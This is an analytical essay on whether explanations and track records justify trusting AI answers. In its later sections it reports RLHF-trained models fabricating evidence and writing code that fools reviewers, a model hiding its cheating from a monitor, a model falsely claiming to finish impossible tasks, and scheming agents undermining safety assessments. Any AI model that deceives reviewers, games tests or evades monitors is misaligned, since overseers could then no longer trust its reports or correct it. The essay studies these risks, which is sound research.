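A convincing explanation can be evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers come with convincing explanations less often than right ones do. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and a reader finds the explanation convincing for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. She then finds 905 explanations convincing, 665 for right answers and 240 for wrong ones. About 73% of those 905 answers are right, so a convincing explanation should raise her confidence only from 70% to about 73%.

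If only 20% of the wrong answers convinced her, she would accept 60 of them along with the same 665 right ones, and about 92% of the answers that convinced her would be right. The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers that convince ÷ share of wrong answers that convince)

The starting odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, but the ratio in brackets is about 1.2 in the first and 4.75 in the second. Better explanations for right answers would hardly help. Even if all 700 convinced her in the first case, the figure would rise only from 73% to 74%. She gains much more if the explanations for wrong answers fail to convince her.

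In the first case, unconvincing explanations are rare but informative. They accompany 35 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so such an answer has only about a 37% chance of being right.

To measure how often right and wrong explanations convince people, someone has to test many explanations on questions with known answers. The results also depend on the reader. An expert might see through four out of five wrong explanations, while a layperson might see through only one. If the same explanation convinces both, it is strong evidence for the expert but very weak evidence for the layperson, who may feel just as sure.

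### Experiments with earlier systems

The best-known experiments on this question date from before chatbots were common. They used small prediction models, so they are out of date on what machines can do, but they did measure how people respond to explanations.

Several early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the machine alone would have done better than the person and machine together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the machine 74.6%, and the machine alone 87.0%. An explanation could have helped simply by making people defer to the machine more often.

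To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues used machines about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, the machine was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the machine's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Another group also saw the words that had most influenced the machine, as estimated by LIME, and reached 88%. This difference between the groups was not significant, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

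The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the machine's answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the machine was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to spot. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite verdict when the machine's confidence was low. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. On the law questions, a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one among the other options.

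One of the researchers, not the machine, produced the explanations for the law questions, condensing some from a test-preparation book and writing similar arguments for the wrong options. The explanations had no connection with how the machine chose its answers, yet they made people more likely to accept its mistakes.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied an explanation that had to be faithful, because it was the formula that made the predictions. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from this simple formula, which used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they were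 no better at following its predictions when they should have.

Two of the apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these errors than people who could not. The formula seems to have distracted them, since the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments. People also corrected the errors better in an experiment where they estimated each price before seeing the model.

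This result does not refute Rudin's case for readable models, because she expects them to help developers and specialists find faults, and these participants were ordinary members of the public. But the experiment shows that even a perfectly faithful display can make users worse at catching errors, because reading the method leaves them less time to look at the apartment.

### Making the check cheaper

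One could conclude that people are simply too lazy or too trusting to use explanations well. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

effort of checking < chance that the answer is wrong × gain from catching the error

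If a participant earns 10 cents more for catching a wrong answer and expects one answer in five to be wrong, she can expect at most 2 extra cents from checking each answer, and that has to justify the effort. An explanation changes this calculation only if it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

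The researchers tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and, for some participants, explained its suggestion. In easy mazes, explanations had no effect on overreliance, which means accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for right ones. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

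A highlighted route works much like the witness from a certifying algorithm, because the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations do not let the user check the answer this way. A list of the factors behind a defendant's risk score may be quick to read, but studying it will not show whether he will commit another offence.

### Explanations written by language models

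Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, usually without being asked. Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 308 American adults in August 2024. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

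| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues don't report the difference between these increases as significant, so it could be due to chance. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a useful aid should do. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sound plausible.

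Whether explanations or sources work better depends on how often the machine is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and participants answered about 48% of questions correctly with explanations alone and about 53% with sources alone. If people behaved the same way with a machine that was right 90% of the time, those figures would be about 72% and 69%. Explanations would do better because they lead people to accept more of the machine's answers, most of which would be correct. People who accepted every answer would score 90%.

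Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Part of this difference may be because careful people click more. The sources were also real and relevant, which a chatbot's sources may not be.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answers they were meant to support. For the question about Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is just under half. These contradictions made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but people still agreed with 69.7% of the contradicted answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

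Participants in a more recent experiment used evidence much more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Warren and colleagues in which people saw a claim, a model's verdict on it and how certain the model was, then decided whether to accept the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some saw no explanation. Everyone could click to open two passages of evidence. Both were opened for every claim by 64% of participants, and only three people opened none. Participants rated the explanations as useful, especially when the model was right or very certain, but did not rate either kind as significantly more useful than the other.

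Differences in effort may explain part of the contrast with Kim's study, since a passage that opens on the same page is easier to read than a website behind a link. Warren's participants were also explicitly asked to accept or decline a verdict. But people can open a passage and still miss an error, so the 64% doesn't show how many wrong verdicts they rejected.

### Must an explanation help people check the answer?

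To account for such results, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help a person and a machine together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision, because an argument that people can check is useful even if it misdescribes how the answer was found.

One comparison covers 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the machine's answer, and the team of person and machine did not outperform both of its members working alone. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the team outperformed both. Those five used trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two kinds of multiple-choice question on which people could interact with the machine.

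The other three results, two from Bansal and colleagues and one from a study of image classification, seem to contradict the theory. In each, teams outperformed both the person and the machine working alone, even though the explanations did not allow verification. But teams also did so when they saw only the machine's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the successful studies used different tasks from the unsuccessful ones, and something else about those tasks could explain the difference. Fok and Weld also judged for themselves which explanations allow verification, already knowing the results. The maze studies are better evidence for their argument because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took within a single task.

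Fok and Weld also make testable predictions. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, they expect that showing a route to one exit won't help, because the user would still have to search for shorter routes to the others. Showing the shortest route to each exit should help. Even in the simpler maze task, where a valid route proves that the exit can be reached, a route that runs through a wall leaves open whether another route exists.

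Explanations that expose a blatant fault are a harder case for the theory. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to disregard the diagnosis, even though she has not checked whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept that this can improve decisions but expect it to be rare. A machine can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, or right despite a bad explanation. The doctor also still has to make the diagnosis herself after rejecting the machine's answer.

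Outperforming both parties is also a demanding standard. Suppose a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, a program 90%, and the doctor with the program's explanations 85%. The explanations fail this standard, but if the law requires a doctor to make the decision, patients are much better off when the doctor has the explanations. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations can be useful in this way because they make people trust the machine more.

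A related objection concerns the usual definition of overreliance, which counts every wrong answer that a person accepts. If a person is right 60% of the time and a machine 99.999% of the time, accepting the machine's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Overreliance figures therefore measure how many errors people accept, not how often they act unreasonably.

The theory covers decisions about single cases, but people also want explanations for other purposes. Practitioners interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) said that overall statistics were not enough to validate a model. They wanted to know what it had learned, sometimes with help from specialists who could recognise an irrelevant correlation. Some needed explanations for audits, and others hoped to learn from disagreements between experts and models. Most of this work requires explanations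 that are faithful to the model. A developer who relies on an unfaithful one may try to correct a fault the model doesn't have and leave the real fault in place.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a certain kind of error, the reward model can score answers with that error as highly as correct ones. The language model can therefore improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are harder to notice.

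In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can produce a misleading model when nobody intends it to. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because their reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

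The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. Reviewers also approved many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
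|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training can therefore make approval less informative. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and reviewers approve 95% of its right answers, both before and after training. If they approve wrong answers at the rates in the first row, the chance that an approved answer is right falls from about 84% to about 77%, even though the model is just as accurate.

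Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were often clumsy, and some supported one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up quotations with statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a reviewer cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model produced tangled code that reviewers found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests instead. One of its programs passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

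Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs from the network's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

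The models had only 7 billion parameters each, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits. More time or better tools might have reduced the effect. The result also doesn't mean that training for persuasiveness always makes people less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' debate experiment, judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, but each debater had an opponent who could point out its errors, while Wen's reviewers heard only one side.

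Automated monitors seem to have the same problem as human raters. In later research by Baker and colleagues, a model learned during training to hide its cheating from such a monitor. Kim and colleagues link the length of chatbots' explanations to training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer detailed answers. If they are right, chatbots give long explanations partly because earlier users liked them, whether or not the explanations helped anyone find errors.

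### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems could out-persuade expert humans (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Their paper describes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, and they later added a follow-up survey from September. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person, without being told which.

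The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

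The AI systems' advantage in the policy discussions seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number fell to about 12 and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-checker found inaccurate.

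Five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the human persuaders.

The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were instructed to argue for a position. Their arguments were not explanations of how they had reached an answer, so they can't be assessed for faithfulness to that process. Policy proposals also have no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion could be for the better or for the worse. The researchers never compared an answer given with reasons to the same answer without them. A population forecast with 37 supporting claims might well convince a council more than one with 12. But to find out whether the extra claims also led the council to accept more false forecasts, researchers would need forecasts whose outcomes they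 already knew.

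## Track records and judgements that nobody can check

The council could judge a forecasting system by how often its past forecasts came true, rather than by its explanations. People judge many machines this way. Most of us trust a pocket calculator without knowing how it multiplies, because calculators have always given us the right answer. But past results justify trusting new answers only under certain conditions, which are hardest to meet when nobody will ever check the new answers.

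### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations. In their view, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck is no reason to expect another. The drinker doesn't have to know how either machine works.

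A user needs some way to tell a reliable machine from a lucky one. Durán and Formanek suggest four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Developers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can build several different models and see whether they give the same result. They can draw on what is known about which programming techniques have worked or failed. And experts can judge whether the assumptions are sensible and the results plausible.

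Durán and Formanek illustrate the comparison of models with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other represented regional populations linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, although the second predicted a 5–10% higher share of people infected. Agreement between such different models is a reason to believe the timing, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers gave both the same starting conditions, and a mistake there would have affected both.

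Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require people to have reasons to think their sources of evidence are reliable. A researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to say why it is reliable, and perhaps why those reasons are good. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three groups: technical performance, such as accuracy in tests and the handling of data; how well the system incorporates established scientific knowledge; and scrutiny by the wider scientific community. He considers a system reliable if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it has not yet handled, so a track record is evidence of reliability rather than reliability itself.

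Durán's main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features alone. It scored 0.954 on AUC, a standard measure of classifiers. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Durán argues that the score, though high on either reading, did not justify believing that anyone was a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any established theory of criminal behaviour.

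This verdict fits awkwardly with reliabilism. If the network would classify 95% of new faces correctly, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its answers even without a theory. A better argument for Durán is that the score might not last. He doubts that it would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs, and he notes that developers can raise a score by choosing the data and adjusting the settings. On this argument, the missing theory matters because it makes the record less likely to continue.

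### Does reliability make transparency unnecessary?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine and argue that transparency alone can't justify trust. Suppose one program classifies moles and a second explains the result by pointing to a mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor still needs a reason to believe that the explanation describes the first program, even if she feels she now understands it, and the second program is usually opaque too. Using a third program to explain the second would leave her with the same problem.

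This argument works against post-hoc explanations but not against a model that people can read directly, such as the Broward County rules, which needs no second program to explain it. The doctor also doesn't need to see inside the explaining program if researchers have tested it, for instance by checking whether its explanations change when they scramble the first program's weights. Those tests would give the explanations their own track record, which a reliabilist should welcome. Transparency is still not enough, for the simpler reason that a correctly described method may be a bad one.

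Durán and Jongsma are less consistent about whether transparency is necessary. They first say computational reliabilism doesn't require it. Medical staff can be justified in trusting a program that calculates chemotherapy doses because the program is reliable, even if they can't see how it works. Later in the paper, they call transparency necessary but not sufficient and propose adding it to the list of evidence. The more defensible position is that transparency is one useful kind of evidence among several, and that a system can have enough of the other kinds to justify trust without it.

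One could also object that all of this evidence depends on some degree of method transparency, which includes access to the procedure and the data. Someone has to examine a program's code to verify it, and the training data to find out whether the scans came from a suitable mix of patients. Nobody can tell from a system's answers alone whether its developers built accepted science into it.

A reliabilist can correctly reply that nobody has to trace how the network turned this scan into this diagnosis, and that the doctor can leave the inspection to others. Both sides then want people to examine how a system was made, and disagree only about how far into it anyone has to look. Some of the evidence is also weaker for machine learning than for simulations, because developers can verify that their training software runs correctly without finding out what the network learned.

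Even a justified belief may not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors can accept the same prediction and both put safety first, yet act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### What a clean record shows

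Suppose a hospital checks 300 of a program's readings and finds no errors. If each reading has the same chance p of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^300

If p is 1%, the probability of a clean record is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and higher error rates make it even less likely. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This means that a hospital that always sets its limits this way will set them too low at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that would also depend on what the hospital knew about the program beforehand.

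A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of checked cases:

| Checked cases, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A single error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The hospital may care more about missed tumours than about errors in general. If 5% of the 300 patients had tumours, only 15 readings tested whether the program misses them. Even if the program got all 15 right, it could still miss up to about 18% of tumours.

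The errors may not be independent either. If the 300 scans came from 30 patients, ten from each, and the program tends to be right or wrong about all ten of a patient's scans together, the hospital has closer to 30 cases than 300. The limit is then nearer 9.5%.

The calculation also doesn't cover new kinds of cases. Suppose a tenth of next year's patients have a condition that none of the 300 had. The program could be wrong about all of these patients and still have the same record, so the limit on its overall error rate rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%.

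A track record can't easily show that failures are very rare, even when the cases stay the same. The hospital would need about three million correct readings to show that a failure happens less than once in a million. A low error rate can also hide how serious the errors are, a point that Durán credits to Humphreys. Inspecting how people built and tested a system can help here. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of faults in its software. The developers hadn't tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose. An inspector could have noticed all of this before the machine harmed its first patient.

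### Which cases count, and whether they stay the same

Every case belongs to many groups. Suppose a hospital's program reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right, including 891 of 900 adults but only 59 of 100 children. For a six-year-old, the relevant rate seems to be 59%, not 95%. But the program may do better with older children, or with one brand of scanner. The hospital could keep narrowing the group until it contained only three earlier patients, too few to show much about the program's accuracy.

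Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. Durán's "appropriate range of cases" describes what is needed without showing how to find it. He accepts that judgements of reliability are provisional and that a system may be reliable in one place only. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. This comparison measures agreement rather than correctness, so some of the disagreements may reflect different medical customs, but it still shows that a system's good reputation in one place can be a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

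Using a system can itself change the conditions. Durán describes a network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for patients and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate for the patients in its data, but the outcomes depended on the care each group had received. Suppose the asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals treated them more intensively. If doctors relied on the prediction and sent such patients home, they would remove the treatment that had made the prediction true.

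Where answers can be checked, it is best to keep checking them. A hospital in Copenhagen could test a program from New York on 300 of its own cases before relying on it, then on a few dozen more each month in case something changes. Knowing how the program works can help the hospital choose which cases to test. If it knows that the program was trained mainly on adults' cases, it can start with children's.

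### What entitles scientists to rely on deep learning

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He thinks their reliance can be justified, but not by past accuracy alone. The record of deep learning as a whole isn't enough evidence, partly because nobody knows how many failed attempts scientists never reported. They therefore look at a particular model's record, usually on test data that they randomly set aside before training.

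Such a test shows how well the model does on data from the same source. Duede gives two reasons to be cautious about data from elsewhere. First, in many fields, extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, and even a large test set may miss most of the kinds that will eventually occur. Second, training can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use, a problem researchers call underspecification.

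Transparency can add something to a track record. Suppose two programs each read 980 of 1,000 test scans correctly, but one has learned to examine the edges of a mass and the other has learned to look for the word "portable" on the image. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the first would do as well as before and the second would fail. A longer record from the original hospital might never reveal this difference, but a faithful account of either program's method would.

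Duede then asks whether scientists could rely on a network as they rely on an instrument. A Geiger counter works because radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas, which happens whether or not the user understands it. People trusted thermometers, litmus and telescopes long before they had theories to explain them. In each case, a physical process links the instrument's behaviour to the thing it measures, and experience has shown under what conditions it holds. Scientists trust simulations, by contrast, because they know which equations the program solves and why its procedure approximates the solution.

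Duede argues that neural networks fit neither description. Their answers come from a learned function, not from a physical process like the expansion of mercury. Scientists can write down every number in that function but don't know what principles it embodies, if any, or when those principles would fail. Neural networks also differ from human experts, whom we trust partly because we assume they have good reasons for their claims. Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification.

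Durán lists Duede's paper as a recent critique of reliabilism, but the two agree that accuracy in tests is not enough to justify trust. Durán would add evidence from scientific theory and expert debate. For example, the AI system BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that it might harm patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. This debate gave people good reason to take the proposal seriously. But the laboratory tests were a check on the answer, so they show little about how far to trust the system on proposals that nobody tests.

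### Answers that never enter the record

A track record contains only the answers that somebody checked. When a program reads scans for tumours, doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans it flagged. If it misses a tumour that another hospital finds years later, its record on the scans it called clear may still look perfect. People may check fewer of a program's answers as they trust it more, which makes its record weaker evidence about the unchecked ones.

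The council's forecasting system has a track record only for one-year forecasts, and small errors can accumulate over longer periods. Suppose the system underestimates population growth by half a percentage point every year. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide an error of that size in a one-year forecast. Over twenty years, the error would grow to about 10% (1.005^20 ≈ 1.105), which is as large as the decline the system predicts.

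The council could ask the developers to give the system only the data available in 2006 and have it forecast the population in 2026. A modern language model has probably been trained on text about what happened in those years, so it might reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. The developers could train a new model on nothing written after 2006. That would test the new model fairly, but the new model would have been trained on much less text than the system the council wants to use.

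### From easier problems to harder ones

Carlsmith, writing about whether AI systems can take over AI safety research, distinguishes two ways to evaluate work. To find out whether a new string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can examine what it says (output-focused evaluation) or ask who wrote it and how (process-focused evaluation). In practice people combine the two. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get things right, so she doesn't need to examine every line for tricks. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system.

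Process-focused evaluation is broader than method transparency. Carlsmith includes both tools for seeing inside a system and what he calls behavioural science, the study of how systems act in many different situations. The aim of both is to use how a system does on tasks that people can check to predict how it will do on tasks that they can't.

Suppose people can check a system's answers to physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train it on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. Doing well would be some evidence that training on levels 1 and 2 would prepare it for level 3. If people could check nine levels, they could test this one-level jump eight times and see whether accuracy was falling. They would still have to assume that the next jump resembled the earlier ones. It might not, for example if the first level they couldn't check required an idea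 that the easier problems never used.

Carlsmith thinks that such studies can be extremely powerful even without much transparency, as long as the system isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. A scheming system could behave well only on the problems it expects people to check.

Even a system that isn't scheming can learn what looks right to its judges instead of what is right. Suppose one system has learned to solve physics problems and another has learned to write solutions that physicists accept. On levels 1 and 2 the physicists catch every mistake, so both systems have to write correct solutions. On level 3 the physicists miss some mistakes, and only the second system makes more of the kind they miss. This is underspecification again, because the tests on levels 1 and 2 can't distinguish two systems that differ only where physicists miss mistakes.

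Researchers could look for this difference by having laypeople reward a system's answers to questions that experts can check, then having the experts count how often the system exploits the laypeople's mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends experiments on such tasks, which are easy for experts to supervise but hard for anyone else. Wen and colleagues' study of hurried reviewers suggests that exploitation is a real possibility. But a training method that prevents it with lay judges might still fail when the judges are the best experts available.

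Transparency has a more distinctive role here than in most of the earlier examples. Researchers at Anthropic want to know whether a model's outputs appear benign and whether it arrives at them "for the right reason". If people could see that a network was working out the physics rather than predicting the judges' reactions, they would have evidence that no number of correct answers on easier levels could provide. They would need a faithful view of the network's internal computation, not just its stated reasoning, and present methods give only a partial view.

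Another approach is to reward good steps instead of good results. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for training systems this way, including for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. People could reward a forecasting system for handling birth rates properly without waiting until 2046 to see whether its forecast was right. But they would still have to judge which steps are good, so the system could learn to produce steps that only look good.

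### How honest research could produce a false assurance

The UK AI Security Institute's argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies these worries to a plan for making advanced AI safe. Under this plan, AI agents help researchers to assess whether the next generation of AI is safe. If it seems safe, developers release it, and it helps to assess the generation after that. The argument assumes that the agents are not scheming. Its steps are roughly these:

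1. Developers decide whether to release each new system on the basis of an overall assessment, which estimates how likely the system is to be scheming.
2. Producing this assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The assessment and the research behind it will therefore contain errors that reviewers tend to miss.
4. These errors will be harder to spot when AI agents do the research than when people do.
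5. Developers can't count on experience to correct the errors in time, because a dangerous system may do catastrophic harm once they release it.
6. Agents must therefore do the hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet has a proven way to train them to do so.

The second step rests mainly on judging what safety tests show and on combining many uncertain results into one estimate. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour after release. Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

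The paper supports its third step with errors in current systems. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks, for instance, the model falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples. Systems can therefore give false assurances, but people caught these, so the figure doesn't measure how many others go unnoticed.

The fourth step matters most for deciding who should do the research. If human safety research had as many hidden errors, the argument would be a reason to distrust all such research rather than to keep agents out of it. The paper gives several reasons to expect agents to do worse, and a visible method would help more with some than with others.

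**Optimisation for approval.** Training on human feedback favours errors that reviewers don't notice, and it can make the agents' stated reasoning look good too. Access to the training procedure is more helpful than that reasoning, because it shows what the developers rewarded and therefore which kinds of approval to discount. Developers could also reserve some reviewers and tests for evaluation only. That would work until they started using those reviews to choose between agents, because they would then gradually select for errors that the reserved reviewers miss as well.

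**Unfamiliar mistakes.** Agents may make errors that no human researcher would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell it is being tested. A complete record of the experiment would contain the file name, and a reviewer could spot the problem once somebody had thought of it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, which could reveal a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check. Reviewers may therefore miss such mistakes even when they can see the whole method.

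**Correlated evidence.** Safety papers can share a hidden assumption, like the three studies behind the population forecast, and the error from treating them as independent grows with the number of papers. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that a system is or isn't scheming. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2^10), a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. If all ten depend so heavily on the same theory of how AI systems behave that they amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. An assessor who treated those ten papers as independent would understate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

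Method transparency helps most with this problem. An assessor can't tell from ten conclusions alone whether they are independent, but if she can see the methods, she can look for shared data, shared assumptions and agents with the same weights. She could record these links in a diagram and calculate how a failure of one assumption would affect the whole, as some engineers do when they assess the safety of other systems. But she can record only the links she notices. The paper adds that a group of results can be connected even when no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs may not be enough.

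Agents may also produce far more papers than anyone can read, which makes links between them harder to notice and pressures reviewers to hurry. An agent could select the ten most important papers for a reviewer, but she would then depend on its judgement of what is important.

**Arguments that humans can't follow.** An agent might support its conclusion with concepts that people don't have, or with patterns drawn from more data than anyone could study. Seeing the full argument would not help people judge it. If the agent can put the argument into a formal language, a proof assistant can check it, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what "safe" means. If the agent can't do this, people need another AI system to assess the argument, and they have to ask why they should trust that system.

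Carlsmith's essay can be used to reply to the Institute's argument. He points out that automating any science requires ways to evaluate the results, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve much of the problem. He also thinks that a large part of safety research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have been fairly good at evaluating. Agents could do that part first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. They would be very useful even if they only matched the best human researchers, and work at that level is easier to assess than superhuman work.

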